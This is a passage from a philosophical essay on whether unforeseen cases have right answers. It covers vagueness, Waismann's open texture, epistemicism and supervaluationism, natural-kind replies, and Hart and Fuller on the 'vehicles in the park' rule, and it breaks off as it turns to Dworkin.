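# Open texture, vagueness and epistemicism: is there a right answer in cases our value concepts did not foresee?

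## What the question is and the terms it needs

People learn words such as "cat", "mother" and "permissible" from familiar cases, and they write rules with familiar cases in mind. Sometimes an unforeseen case turns up, one that nobody had in mind when they used the word or drafted the rule. Philosophers disagree about whether the word applies or fails to apply to such a case before anyone has given a verdict. Most of their debate is about vagueness and "open texture", a term from the Austrian-born philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Courts and doctors have to rule on unforeseen cases, and lately so do AI systems that must extend human values to options nobody described to them. A verdict on an unforeseen case can be incorrect only if the case has a right answer. Otherwise, a bad verdict must be bad for some other reason.

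A dispute about a taco restaurant is a good small example. Martin Quintana wanted to open a restaurant in a plaza he owned in Fort Wayne, Indiana, but a written commitment for the site allowed only a sandwich bar selling "made-to-order" or "subway-style" sandwiches. The city's plan commission refused to amend the commitment to add tacos and burritos, and Quintana sued. In May 2024, Judge Craig Bobay held that Quintana had never needed the amendment, because tacos and burritos are "Mexican-style sandwiches" (Newsday, 2024). The drafters had probably not thought about tacos, and seem to have had a particular sort of sandwich counter in mind.

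One natural reaction is that we must find out: consult a dictionary, look at how people talk, compare a taco with the things everyone calls sandwiches. This gets less far than one would hope. The dictionary entry that Peters, in *Are Burritos Sandwiches*, quotes begins with two or more slices of bread, or a split roll, around a filling, and ends with "something resembling a sandwich", so it supports either answer. In 2006 a Massachusetts judge, Jeffrey Locke, had used a dictionary and his own common sense to reach the opposite result. The bakery chain Panera had a lease that kept out other restaurants with substantial sandwich sales, and Locke held that the burritos of a prospective neighbour were not sandwiches. (His case was not wholly unforeseen, or should not have been. As *The Real McCoy Sandwich Edition* (2006) recounts, he thought it fair to assume that Panera knew of Mexican restaurants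 nearby and could have drafted a broader clause.)

The other reaction is that there is no answer to find, and we must decide. Its best-known statement comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in a complaint about science fiction in philosophy that Parfit (1984) quotes and answers in *Reasons and Persons*. Quine wrote that to ask what sameness of person "logically requires" in unprecedented circumstances is to suppose that words have a force beyond the one our past needs gave them. Parfit replied that imagined cases arouse strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves, not our words. His reply describes people's reactions fairly, but it does not show that the beliefs are true, and Parfit himself went on to argue that some of them are false.

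### Why a verdict can be hard to give

Before choosing whether to find out the answer to a hard case or decide it, it helps to know why the case is hard. Often somebody just lacks a fact. Murder inquiries used to stall when the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have distinct fingerprints. The word "murderer" was not the problem. Roy Sorensen, who gives this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, calls such cases borderline only relative to some means of settling them.

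The missing fact may be about the kind of thing we are looking at, rather than the particular one in front of us. Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, imagines that something strange happens to an unknown animal, and we wonder whether it has survived or has reproduced, so that we are now looking at a new one. An observer could know every detail of the process and still not know whether animals of this kind go through it as part of their natural development. People therefore conclude too quickly that they know all the facts and that only a choice remains. Similarly, Sorensen points out that the question of where a snake's tail begins sounds unanswerable, but one can locate the tail by tracing down from the rib cage.

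Ambiguity is a different and easier problem, because it disappears once the speaker explains which sense of a word she meant. "Child", for example, can mean someone's offspring or someone immature, so a forty-year-old woman is a child in the first sense but not in the second.

Settling on the sense of "child" that concerns immaturity leaves a harder problem, because nobody can name the day on which a person stops being a child. The word is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases along a scale, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply even for someone who knows the other relevant facts. The speaker cannot remove this vagueness by announcing what she meant. She can use "child" for anyone under eighteen, but her listeners will take her to be giving the word a special sense for a special purpose.

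Sorensen supports this with a comparison. A professor who spells "judgment" without the middle "e" does not retract anything on learning that "judgement" is also correct. But if he calls Martha a woman and then learns that she is younger than she looks, and a borderline case, he will hedge. He responds to this news as he would to evidence, which is odd if he was free to describe her either way. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro thinks that speakers do have this freedom, and that a verdict in a borderline case is true because a competent speaker gives it and the audience accepts it. The comparison counts against Shapiro's view, though perhaps not decisively, since the professor may only be withdrawing the suggestion that everyone else has to agree with him.

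Open texture is the possibility that, however tightly people define a concept, a case could arise in which neither its use nor the other facts settle whether it applies. This can happen even when the concept involves no scale. Sorensen asks whether you have decapitated a two-headed man if you cut off one of his heads. For every person anyone has met, removing a head, removing the head and making the person headless are the same thing. For this man they differ, and past use of "decapitate" fits more than one of them. We could stipulate that the word means "remove a head", but then we would be answering a different question.

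The literature does not always separate vagueness from open texture. Sorensen counts the decapitation riddle as a qualitative sort of vagueness. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American pragmatist, gave an early definition of "vague" in 1902 that refers to situations the speaker had not contemplated. He called a proposition vague if the speaker's habits of language leave it uncertain whether he would have counted those situations as allowed or excluded. The two are still worth separating, because vagueness arises even in very familiar cases, such as that of a fifteen-year-old, and some unforeseen cases, such as the taco and the two-headed man, involve no scale.

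### The sorites

Vagueness matters so much to philosophers because it produces a paradox, usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC, whose name comes from the Greek word for a heap. A sorites argument moves by steps too small to matter from a clear case of a word to an absurd one. Sorensen's version uses days of age:

1. A one-day-old human being is a child.
2. For every number *n*, if an *n*-day-old human being is a child, then so is a human being of *n* + 1 days.
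3. Therefore a 36,500-day-old human being is a child.

Line 2, applied 36,499 times, takes us from the newborn to someone about a hundred years old. Line 1 is plainly true and line 3 plainly false, and the reasoning looks valid. The obvious culprit is line 2. But to deny line 2 is, in ordinary logic, to accept this:

*For some number n, an n-day-old human being is a child and a human being of n + 1 days is not.*

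In other words, there is a last day of childhood. Hardly anyone believes this when they first hear it, and nobody can say which day it is. Much of the dispute between theories of vagueness is about how to treat this claim.

A sorites needs an ordered series of values, neighbours that differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first item and false of the last (*Sorites Paradox*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). The trouble over Quintana's tacos did not arise from such a series. Philosophers developed most of the theories below for cases like heaps and ages, so applying them to an unforeseen case takes a further argument.

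### Bivalence, excluded middle and the rival theories

Bivalence is the logical principle that every statement with a fixed meaning is either true or false. The similar-sounding law of excluded middle is the principle that every statement of the form "P or not P" is true. Unlike bivalence, it does not guarantee that "P" and "not P" each have a truth value.

A precisification is an acceptable way of making a vague word completely sharp without disturbing its clear cases. Suppose, for simplicity, that "child" has just two, one on which childhood ends at the thirteenth birthday and one on which it ends at the eighteenth. If Ana is fifteen, "Ana is a child" is false on the first and true on the second. "Either Ana is a child or she is not" is true on both, because one of its halves is true on each. Suppose also that a statement counts as true only if it is true on every precisification, and as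 false only if it is false on every one. The "or" statement is then true although neither of its halves is, as critics have been quick to point out. This view keeps excluded middle but gives up bivalence, since "Ana is a child" is neither true nor false.

That is the core of supervaluationism. Its defenders usually attribute vagueness to language, because speakers have never settled exactly what "child" means and haven't needed to. They accept that childhood has a last day, since there is one on every precisification, but they don't accept of any particular day that it is the last.

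Other philosophers locate the indeterminacy in the facts themselves. On this view, called worldly indeterminacy, even a perfect language would not remove it, because there is no determinate fact about whether some objects have certain properties.

Epistemicists keep bivalence and explain vagueness as ignorance. Timothy Williamson, the best-known of them, holds that removing one particular grain of sand turns a heap into something else, and that we can never know which grain. On this view, everyone, including Ana, either is a child or is not.

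Supervaluationism and worldly indeterminacy are both indeterminist theories, which hold that at least some questions are indeterminate, meaning that no fact, known or unknown, settles them. But supervaluationism may reduce either to worldly indeterminacy or to the view that vagueness is ignorance. Trenton Merricks (2001), in *Varieties of Vagueness*, considers Harry, who has a questionable amount of hair, and the sentence "'Bald' describes Harry". If that sentence has a determinate truth value, then anyone who knew the value would know whether Harry is bald, so the vagueness is ignorance. If it has none, then there is no fact about whether an object, the word "bald", has the property of describing Harry, and that is indeterminacy in the world. A supervaluationist can answer that "describes" is vague too, so the sentence makes many claims at once, some true and some false. Merricks replies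 that someone who knew the truth value of each claim would have nothing left to be undecided about, so the vagueness would again be ignorance.

His opponents can still point out that they are not committed to an exact number of hairs at which baldness ends. But for the question of right answers, whether there is any indeterminacy matters more than where it lies.

### What would count as a mistake

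A straightforward mistake is a verdict that is false, rather than neither true nor false, given what the word meant when the speaker used it. Someone who calls a hundred-year-old man a child, meaning that he is not yet an adult, makes one. One test for a straightforward mistake is whether you would correct it by asserting the opposite. The rival theories all allow for such mistakes about clear cases, but they differ on whether verdicts on borderline and unforeseen cases can be mistaken in the same way.

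Suppose it is indeterminate whether Ana is a child, and someone asserts that she is. He makes a mistake, because he presents as true something that is not true. But his claim is not false either, so anyone who denies it makes the same mistake. He therefore cannot correct himself by switching to the denial, and can only withdraw his claim.

A verdict without grounds may still be true, as a guess may be. Sorensen argues that if you concede that a ferry is borderline seaworthy, you concede that you do not know it to be seaworthy, whether or not it is. Judges cannot plead ignorance, so in borderline cases they assert more than their evidence supports, and irrelevant things, even what they had for lunch, can influence them. Sorensen suggests that a weighted lottery would at least remove the bias. In *Is a Burrito a Sandwich?*, Florestal (2008) argues that Judge Locke's appeal to common sense masked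 an unconscious bias, and she connects the case with race, class and culture. If she is right, his verdict that burritos are not sandwiches lacked the support he thought it had, but it could still be true.

An arbitrary verdict has a different defect, which is that nothing favours it over its rival and no further evidence could. Broadview Press' *The Identity of Animals and People* (2011) retells an example of Parfit's in which a club stops meeting and, years later, some of its members form a club with the same name and rules. We already know everything relevant to whether it is the same club. The members may adopt either answer, but their choice would be arbitrary. Parfit calls such questions empty because one could know the full truth about what happened without answering them. An epistemicist would disagree, holding that the old club either still exists or does not, and that the members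 might vote for the wrong answer.

A person may also not be entitled to settle the matter. A club's members may decide about their club, but a passer-by may not, even if he says the same thing they do. A neighbourhood association told Quintana that his plan broke the commitment, but its opinion settled nothing. Bobay's ruling settled what Quintana could sell in that plaza, but not what "sandwich" means in English.

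Hrafn Asgeirsson, a philosopher of law whom Sorensen discusses, distinguishes two questions that a court can easily confuse. The first is whether a borderline case *is* drunk driving, and the second is whether the law *should count* it as drunk driving. A judge is no more reliable than anyone else on the first question, but someone who knows what the legislature intended may do better on the second. A judge could therefore make no mistake about the word and still be wrong about how to treat the case, if there is a fact about how it should be treated. The two questions are easy to separate for "sandwich", but it is much less clear that they are for "permissible", because asking whether an act is permissible is already asking how we should treat it.

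Each of the eight cases that follow raises the question of whether a verdict on it could be false, or could at worst be unsupported, arbitrary or somebody else's to give. We can't answer this just by finding contrary verdicts. The judges Locke and Bobay disagreed about whether a burrito is a sandwich, but they were interpreting different documents, and "sandwich" may not have meant quite the same thing in both. If it did, an epistemicist must say that one judge was simply wrong, even if nobody will ever know which. A supervaluationist who thinks burritos are a borderline case can say that neither was.

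## Waismann's giant cat and radiating gold

Friedrich Waismann introduced open texture in "Verifiability", his contribution to a 1945 symposium. He had belonged to the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists around Moritz Schlick, and had spent years on a book meant to explain Ludwig Wittgenstein's ideas, which began as a joint project with Wittgenstein. His German term for open texture means roughly "the porosity of concepts". Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, credits the English term to William Kneale, who also spoke at the symposium.

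Shapiro and Roberts (2019) quote Waismann's best-known example at length in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. It starts from the statement "There is a cat next door". You open the door and see a cat, which you can touch, pat and get to purr. Waismann asks whether you can then be absolutely certain that the statement was true. Suppose the creature later grows to a gigantic size or, unlike normal cats, comes back to life after dying. Would you say that a new species had appeared, or that this was a cat with extraordinary properties?

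Waismann's other example is gold, which one could define in 1945 by its spectral lines. He imagines a substance that looks like gold and satisfies every chemical test for gold, but emits a new sort of radiation. He concedes that such things do not happen. But they might, and he thinks this shows that we can never rule out a situation in which we would have to modify our definition.

### What Waismann was attacking

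Waismann was arguing against verificationism, the theory that a statement's meaning is the method of verifying it. On the strict version, a statement has no factual meaning unless observations could conclusively verify it. Some philosophers also hoped to translate every statement about a material object, without loss, into statements about sense experience. To translate "There is a cat next door", they would need a complete list of the sights, sounds and textures that would make it true.

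One objection is that we can derive infinitely many predictions from a sentence, so we can confirm it more and more but never verify it completely. Carnap had already made this argument in *Testability and Meaning*, where he conceded that the old requirement of verifiability was too narrow because it excluded some scientific sentences that have factual meaning.

Waismann objects instead that even someone who had run every test on the list would not be finished, because nobody has said what would count for or against a creature's being a cat if it revives from death. As Ogleznev sets out the argument, our verification is incomplete because our definitions are, and our definitions are incomplete because our descriptions of experience are. Waismann compares this with arithmetic. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Nobody can check all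 the numbers, but "even" and "prime" are what he calls closed concepts, because they leave no whole number unclassified. The definition of "cat" would still be incomplete if there were only one animal left to check.

Margalit concludes in *Open Texture* that complete verifiability is not an adequate criterion of meaningfulness. This seems right, since people plainly mean something by "There is a cat next door" even though they cannot verify it completely. But someone could accept this conclusion about verification and still hold that every possible creature either is a cat or is not.

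### The definition, clause by clause

Shapiro and Roberts turn Waismann's remarks into a definition. A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P applies to *a*.

"There could be" means that the troublesome object need not exist. Waismann's argument doesn't depend on there being actual giant cats, and a word can have open texture for centuries without causing any trouble. This makes open texture common and fairly harmless. Shapiro and Roberts distinguish a clear word, which is well enough defined for the situations in which people use it, from a precise one, whose application is determinate in every situation. Ordinary speakers need clear words, while precise ones may exist only in rigorous mathematics.

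"Established use" covers everything speakers have done with the word so far, including any definitions they have given it. So a word can still have open texture even when a statute or dictionary defines it explicitly.

The clause about non-linguistic facts excludes cases of mere ignorance. If the giant creature's ancestry or genes make it a cat, then "cat" applies to it, even if nobody has checked. In a case of open texture, all the non-linguistic facts, known and unknown, still do not settle whether the word applies.

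Because of the last clause, open texture requires both that nothing makes the creature a cat and that nothing rules it out as one. If only the first condition held, one might conclude that the creature is not a cat, just as a person whom nobody has elected is not the mayor.

Defining open texture this way does not show that any word has it. If epistemicists such as Williamson are right, a word's use and the facts together always fix where it stops applying, and no predicate has open texture in Shapiro and Roberts's sense. The cat and the gold show that we would not know what to say, but an epistemicist would expect that too.

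### Whether more accurate rules would help

Waismann said that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people use them in a fluctuating way. People may use "gold" consistently, but no rules could fill all the possible gaps in its definition.

The claim about vagueness is only roughly true. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that we could agree to call a man tall if and only if he is at least 1.835 metres. This settles nearly every case. But people are slightly taller in the morning than in the evening, and the rule does not cover the time of day, posture or thick hair. We could add clauses about those things, but each would contain words with their own borderline cases. Shapiro and Roberts are more careful than Waismann here, and say that definitions eliminate typical vagueness "or at least" attenuate it.

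Open texture means that we cannot close all the gaps in a concept's rules in advance, though we can make a rule for a particular case once somebody has thought of it. We could decide today that no animal that revives from death is a cat. That rule would not settle whether a cat that turned gigantic, or one that began to speak, was still a cat. J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher, imagined a goldfinch that explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf, and zoologists have no rule for such a bird.

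So the difference between vagueness and open texture is mainly one of foresight. We know that "tall" depends on height and only have to choose a cutoff, but we don't know which of the features that cats usually have together will next turn up separately. This matters to anyone who drafts rules, and it is partly why H. L. A. Hart later borrowed the term "open texture" for law. But it doesn't show that one kind of case has a right answer and the other doesn't. Whether a person of borderline height is tall may be just as unsettled as whether the reviving creature is a cat, or both questions may have answers we don't know.

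### Wittgenstein's disappearing chair

The idea, and one of the examples, came from Wittgenstein. In section 80 of the *Philosophical Investigations* he imagines saying that there is a chair over there. He goes to fetch it and it disappears, so it seems to have been an illusion. A few seconds later he can see and touch it, so perhaps the disappearance was the illusion. Then it disappears again. Wittgenstein asks whether we have rules for whether to call such a thing a chair and, if we have none, whether we should conclude that we attach no meaning to the word. In "Verifiability" Waismann tells nearly the same story about a friend who vanishes just before a handshake.

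The *Investigations* did not appear until 1953, but Waismann had access to drafts and had heard Wittgenstein present related ideas. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) traces Waismann's debt to Wittgenstein and argues that Wittgenstein's version is better. Its main objection is that Waismann does not properly distinguish what a word's meaning leaves unsettled (a semantic matter) from what speakers do not know (an epistemic one).

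The complaint is fair. Waismann asks whether we can be *certain* that there was a cat, and he says that nobody can define gold so as to exclude every *doubt*. Certainty and doubt are states of people, who may lack information. Yet he concludes that most of our empirical concepts "are not delimited in all possible directions", which is a claim about concepts. The same jump appears in Margalit's summary of the argument, that no rules can determine how a term applies in all possible situations because we cannot envisage them all. This does not follow, because a case nobody foresaw can still have an answer. Whoever first defined "even number" had never thought of most numbers, but the definition settled which of them are even.

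Shapiro and Roberts advise readers not to rely too heavily on Waismann's talk of verification. They take him to mean that nothing has determined whether the word applies. He probably did mean that, but this reading doesn't supply the missing argument. Wittgenstein's question comes closer, because whether we have a rule ready doesn't depend on whether anyone feels doubtful. An epistemicist can still answer that the meaning of "chair" depends on more than the rules we have ready.

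According to the same article, Waismann also seems to think that only definitions set a concept's boundaries. If facts about the world can determine them too, a concept may have a boundary where nobody has defined one.

### Whether later science could show that we were wrong about gold

The strongest reply to Waismann comes from Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke. On their view, "gold" is a natural kind term. Speakers use it for whatever has the underlying nature that familiar pieces of gold normally have, even if they don't know what that nature is. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, 79.

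Waismann's chemist has run all the tests he knows on the radiating substance and still cannot tell whether it is gold. His successors count the protons. If its atoms have 79, the substance is gold with an unusual property. If they have some other number, it never was gold, even if it passed all the earlier tests. The question therefore had a right answer all along, and a chemist could have got it wrong. Chemists already count the radioactive isotope gold-198 as gold because its atoms have 79 protons, like those of ordinary, non-radioactive gold.

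The same argument may apply to the cat, if ancestry or genes make an animal a cat. Austin thought otherwise about a goldfinch that explodes. He wrote that we do not say we were wrong to call it a goldfinch, because we don't know what to say. Putnam and Kripke could reply that there may still be a right answer, which an ornithologist could find.

This reply works well against Waismann's gold example, since a chemical element was a somewhat unfortunate choice for him, but it is weaker as an answer to open texture in general. Shapiro and Roberts, who take no side on whether nature comes divided into kinds, point out that natural kind terms apply only in worlds sufficiently like ours. Biologists study creatures on this planet, or at least creatures with a similar evolutionary history. If an animal came back from the dead, so much of biology would have failed that we could hardly rely on its present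 categories to classify the animal.

Another problem is telling which words are natural kind terms. Shapiro and Roberts ask who is supposed to have intended a word to pick out a kind, and whether anything in the language marks such words. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. Putnam accepted that which properties are important depends on our interests, but he put the interests of science first. People have other purposes, and it is hard to see why a cook should defer to a botanist on how to classify tomatoes. The reply hardly applies to "chair", "table" and "house", since nobody expects scientists to discover what a chair really is.

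Even "gold" may have open texture. Gold-198 differs from ordinary gold in atomic weight, but chemists count it as gold because it has the same number of protons. They had good reasons for classifying elements this way, since the number of protons explains most of an element's chemical behaviour. But one may wonder whether the way people used the word "gold" before anyone had heard of isotopes already settled the matter, or whether chemists made a new decision.

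### The islanders and the aeroplane

Mark Wilson raised this sort of question in "Predicate Meets Property" (1982). Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, adapts one of Wilson's stories. The Druids live on an isolated island where all the birds fly and nothing else does. They call these creatures "aves". One of them, Edwin, believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things. The islanders have as many beliefs about aves that favour the meaning "bird" as beliefs that favour the meaning "flying thing".

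One day Edwin sees aeroplanes in the sky and calls them aves without hesitation. Later he sees one land and realises that not all aves are living things. He concludes that he meant "flying thing" all along and had a false belief about aves.

But suppose he first sees aeroplanes on the ground. He classes them, again without hesitation, as something other than aves. When one takes off, he realises that not everything that flies is an ave. He now thinks he meant "bird" all along and had a different false belief. Neither he nor anyone else on the island notices a decision or a change of meaning in either version.

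The natural-kind theorist can answer that birds are a natural kind and flying things are not. "Ave" might therefore have meant "bird" from the start, because birds are a reference magnet, a natural property or kind that a word picks out even when speakers' use fits it imperfectly. If so, the islanders who call aeroplanes aves are mistaken, even though they all agree. Whether "permissible" has a reference magnet is a further dispute.

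This is a reasonable thing to say about "ave", but it does not help with Jackman's other example, a real case he also takes from Wilson. Around 1820 naturalists gave the name "Grant's zebra" to a type of zebra found in Kenya. A few years later they named another type, from what is now Zimbabwe, "Chapman's zebra". They then discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river, where one gradually fades into the other, and that both are races of a single species. If the taxonomists had explored the Zambezi before going deep into Zimbabwe, they would probably have "discovered" that Grant's zebra lives in most of East Africa, and the name would have covered the whole species. Both the race and the species are respectable biological groups, so it is hard to see how either could be the only magnet. Zebras in Kenya have striped feet and those in Zimbabwe do not, so the sentence "Grant's zebra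 has striped feet", uttered in 1820, seems to be true or false depending on the route the taxonomists later took.

Wilson thought that cases like these occur "in virtually every case of enlargement of our world view through scientific progress". *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages* (Brandom 2007) describes another real example from his later book. We test the hardness of plastics and rubbers by squeezing them, ceramics by scratching them, and metals by striking them. The tests do not always agree. For a material with intermediate properties, the verdict can depend on whether we worked towards it from brittle materials or from malleable ones. So there may be no plain fact about which of two samples is harder.

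Philosophers have explained Edwin's early use of "ave" in two main ways. One, which Jackman takes from Hartry Field, is that the word partly denotes birds and partly flying things. The two readings work much like precisifications in supervaluationism. "Some aves are tasty" is true on both, and "Aves are found only on this island" is false on both. "All aves lay eggs" is neither true nor false, because it is true of birds and false of flying things. On this account, the arrival of the aeroplanes changes what "ave" means and does not show that Edwin's earlier claims about eggs were mistaken.

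Jackman prefers a second account, temporal externalism, on which later use helps to fix what a speaker meant earlier. Once the islanders have settled on "flying thing", it is true that Edwin always meant "flying thing", and his belief that all aves are alive was false when he held it. Before that, if the future was open, the meaning was unsettled, much as the truth of a prediction can be. Jackman argues that anyone who lets a community's past and present use fix what its members mean has little reason to exclude its future use. In a later paper, *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, he argues that we credit past speakers with more definite meanings than their use up to that time could support, so either future use also counts or meaning does not ultimately rest on use. He does not mention there the option of crediting past speakers with less definite meanings.

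Jackman's view implies that which of Edwin's old beliefs was false depends on whether he first happened to see an aeroplane in the air or on the ground. Jackman admits that many people find it hard to believe that what naturalists did in 1823 could affect what somebody meant in 1820. Wilson seems to have been one of them. He held that any evidence about what a word applies to must be a reasonable extrapolation from what the community was doing at the time.

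Whichever account is right, the story shows that people's feeling of having discovered the answer to an unforeseen case is not evidence that the case already had one. Edwin has that feeling in both versions, yet he reaches contrary verdicts. An epistemicist may still insist that one of them is false, but she can't appeal to how obvious either seemed to him.

### Repairing the word, and whether this corrects an error

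Shapiro and Roberts list three ways a community can respond to such a case: it may decide the case one way or the other, let the word take on more than one sense or vary with context, or coin new words. For "mother", which the philosopher Simon Blackburn uses to illustrate open texture, they suggest new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother".

Waismann gave "A planet is a heavenly body revolving round the sun" as a stock example of a definition. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided by vote to adopt a narrower one, under which Pluto is not a planet. It would be odd to say that a schoolteacher who called Pluto a planet in 1990 was wrong by the standards of the time. If neither use nor the facts had settled the matter before the vote, the vote could not have corrected anyone's mistake. But if "planet" already named a natural kind, the astronomers could have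 voted for the wrong answer, or they could have been right and the teacher wrong.

Splitting the word into two senses does not correct the earlier verdicts either. Brandom describes how "weight" covers both mass, which stays the same far from the Earth, and the pull of gravity, which weakens. Someone who asks whether an object weighs less on a mountain gets a different answer for each sense, and learns that she had asked two questions at once. New words similarly let us state all the facts about the case without answering the question we asked with the old word.

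Many of these cases nevertheless involve an error, usually a general belief that people had taken for granted. Before 1905 physicists assumed that two events either happen at the same time or do not, but Einstein showed that the answer depends on the frame of reference. Edwin likewise believed that everything that flies is alive, which was false however he used the word "ave". New physics or a new object exposed these mistakes before anyone had revised the meaning of a word. How to reclassify the particular case is a separate question, and there may have been no mistake to correct there.

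In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman distinguishes changes in use that people make because they think they have learned something from changes they make for convenience. He thinks only the first kind bears on what earlier speakers meant, so we can sometimes tell a correction from a decision by looking at the motive. This fits the zebra case better than the Pluto case, where astronomers had learned a good deal about the outer solar system and also wanted to keep the list of planets short. Waismann would have doubted that we can always separate corrections from decisions. Before we call an earlier verdict false, we need to know whether the change in use altered the word's meaning, and he thought the expression "same meaning" was too blurred to settle that in every case.

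## A rule against vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher who borrowed Waismann's term, first set out the problem for law in a 1957 lecture at Harvard. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes.

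Hart thought that a word like "vehicle" must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, because otherwise lawmakers could not use it to tell people what to do. These instances make up its core of settled meaning. Around the core is a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instances and lack others. Roller skates, for example, have wheels and carry a person, but they have no engine and do much less damage than a car in a collision.

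A judge can deduce that the rule forbids roller skates if they are vehicles, but logic can't settle whether they are. In Hart's view, the facts about roller skates can't settle it either, however many she collects. She has to take responsibility for a decision that neither language nor facts determine. In doing so she makes a little new law, because until she ruled there was no law on whether skaters could enter the park.

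Her freedom has limits. Ordinary cars fall within the core, so a judge who ruled that a family car is not a vehicle would simply be mistaken. In the penumbra she should decide in the light of social aims. Hart criticises the judge who instead thinks of a standard car, picks out a few of its features (it normally runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself) and treats them as the definition of "vehicle" in every law. Hart thought one might as well toss a penny as use this definition, which makes an electric toy car a vehicle and a bicycle not one, whatever the effect on the park.

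Hart also had in mind a real case, in which prosecutors charged a man named McBoyle over a stolen aeroplane under a federal law against taking a stolen vehicle across state lines. The Supreme Court sided with McBoyle in 1931. Hart allowed that a court might prefer the meaning that first occurs to an ordinary person, because that is fairer in criminal law, but he considered this a choice guided by a social policy, not one required by the meaning of "vehicle".

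On this account, a judge can still go wrong about roller skates. She may fail to notice that she has a choice, or she may pick the ruling that serves the rule's aims worse. Picking the worse ruling need not be a moral failing. Hart points out that a foiled poisoner may say he "ought" to have given his victim a second dose. The judge also goes wrong if she announces that the law forbade roller skates all along, or that it allowed them all along, because the question was not settled before she ruled.

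### How Hart's open texture differs from Waismann's

Hart first called this feature of rules "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he credits Waismann. But Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, argues that Hart used the term quite differently from Waismann. Waismann was thinking of cases nobody could be expected to provide for, such as a cat that grows to a gigantic size. Hart's lawmakers were thinking about cars, but they could easily have considered roller skates or golf carts too. Hart also applied the term to any rule with "a fringe of vagueness", so for him it includes ordinary borderline cases.

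Bix suggests connecting the two ideas by imagining a draftsman who spends many hours listing everything that might turn up in a park and count as a vehicle, and writes a clause for each. Only really strange objects would then remain unforeseen, and Hart's problem would start to look like Waismann's.

Hart did not want lawmakers to go to such lengths. He considered a proposal that courts give each general word a fixed list of conditions and apply it in every case. He objected that this would leave the law unable to adapt to circumstances nobody had thought about, not that it was impossible. Bix therefore reads Hart as mainly making a policy argument about how courts should apply rules, rather than proving from the nature of language that judges must have discretion. Such a proof would be hard to give. Bix reports the philosopher Gordon Baker's objection that arguing from open texture to indeterminacy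 is circular, because Waismann had already built indeterminacy into the term.

If Bix is right, whether a penumbral case has an answer depends partly on legal practice. Suppose two countries have the same rule about vehicles, but in one the courts always apply the definition Hart mocked. That country's law bars the electric toy car. This answer is silly, but a judge who let the car in would be making a mistake. The other country's law may have no answer, even though the word "vehicle" means the same to people in both.

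Bix also notices that rules create a need for answers that conversation does not. If a friend in the park points at a toy car and calls it "that vehicle", you may find this quaint, but you understand her and let it pass. You would correct her if she said it of a banana. But people have to know exactly what a rule covers, because they must act on it. Hart thought that when a court decides this, it incidentally settles what the word means "for the purpose of this rule". Roller skates might thus count as vehicles under the park rule but not under the law of theft.

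### Fuller's war memorial

Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, attacked Hart's idea of the core, which looks like the safest part of his account. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asks what Hart would say if some local patriots wanted to mount a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park. Other citizens think the memorial is an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is as clear a case of a vehicle as any, yet it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to cover memorials.

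Fuller accepts that some cases are easy, but he thinks this is because we can see, without stopping to think, that every plausible purpose of the rule leads to the same result. Whether the aim is to keep the park quiet or to protect pedestrians, a noisy car must stay out, so it doesn't matter whether the car is a Ford or a Cadillac. Neither aim is a reason to exclude a truck on a pedestal, since it makes no noise and runs nobody over.

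His other example is a law that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was sitting upright and snoring at three in the morning while he waited for a delayed train. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who let the passenger go and fined the other man would be unfaithful to the law, and he plainly thinks she would not.

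*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller took Hart to claim that the ordinary meaning of individual words fixes the core of a rule. This reading may be unfair to Hart. He had asked whether bicycles and skates are vehicles "for the purpose of the rule", so perhaps he could have treated the memorial as a penumbral case. But Fuller's conclusion also goes further than his examples support. He wanted to show that the words of a rule never determine its application by themselves, and the memorial shows at most that they sometimes give a bad result. An opponent can say that the memorial breaks the rule and that the town should make an exception for it, since people often make exceptions to a rule while accepting that it applies.

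Fuller thinks a judge is most likely to go wrong about a rule's purpose. A judge who fines the snoring passenger gets the law wrong, even if everything she says about the passenger is true. So a judge can be plainly mistaken about an unforeseen case, but only where the rule's purpose is definite enough. A silent electric toy car can still trip people up, so it defeats one of the purposes Fuller mentions but not the other. Hart made a similar point about lawmakers' aims in *The Concept of Law*. Until someone brings a toy car to the park, the lawmakers have not decided how much peace and quiet to give up for the sake of children who like toy cars. But Fuller thought a judge looking for a rule's purpose should ask what good the rule could sensibly serve, rather than what the lawmakers had in mind. The first question may have an answer even where the lawmakers had no intention about the case.

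### Dworkin's right answers

Hart had foreseen a more ambitious reply, that the aims and policies guiding a judge in the penumbra are themselves part of the law. On this view, the judge draws out what was already "latent" in the rule and does not choose at all. Hart did not accept this, first because he thought it less mysterious to say that laws are incomplete and that judges complete them sensibly. Second, he thought that treating every legal question like the one about roller skates obscures the fact that the core binds judges.

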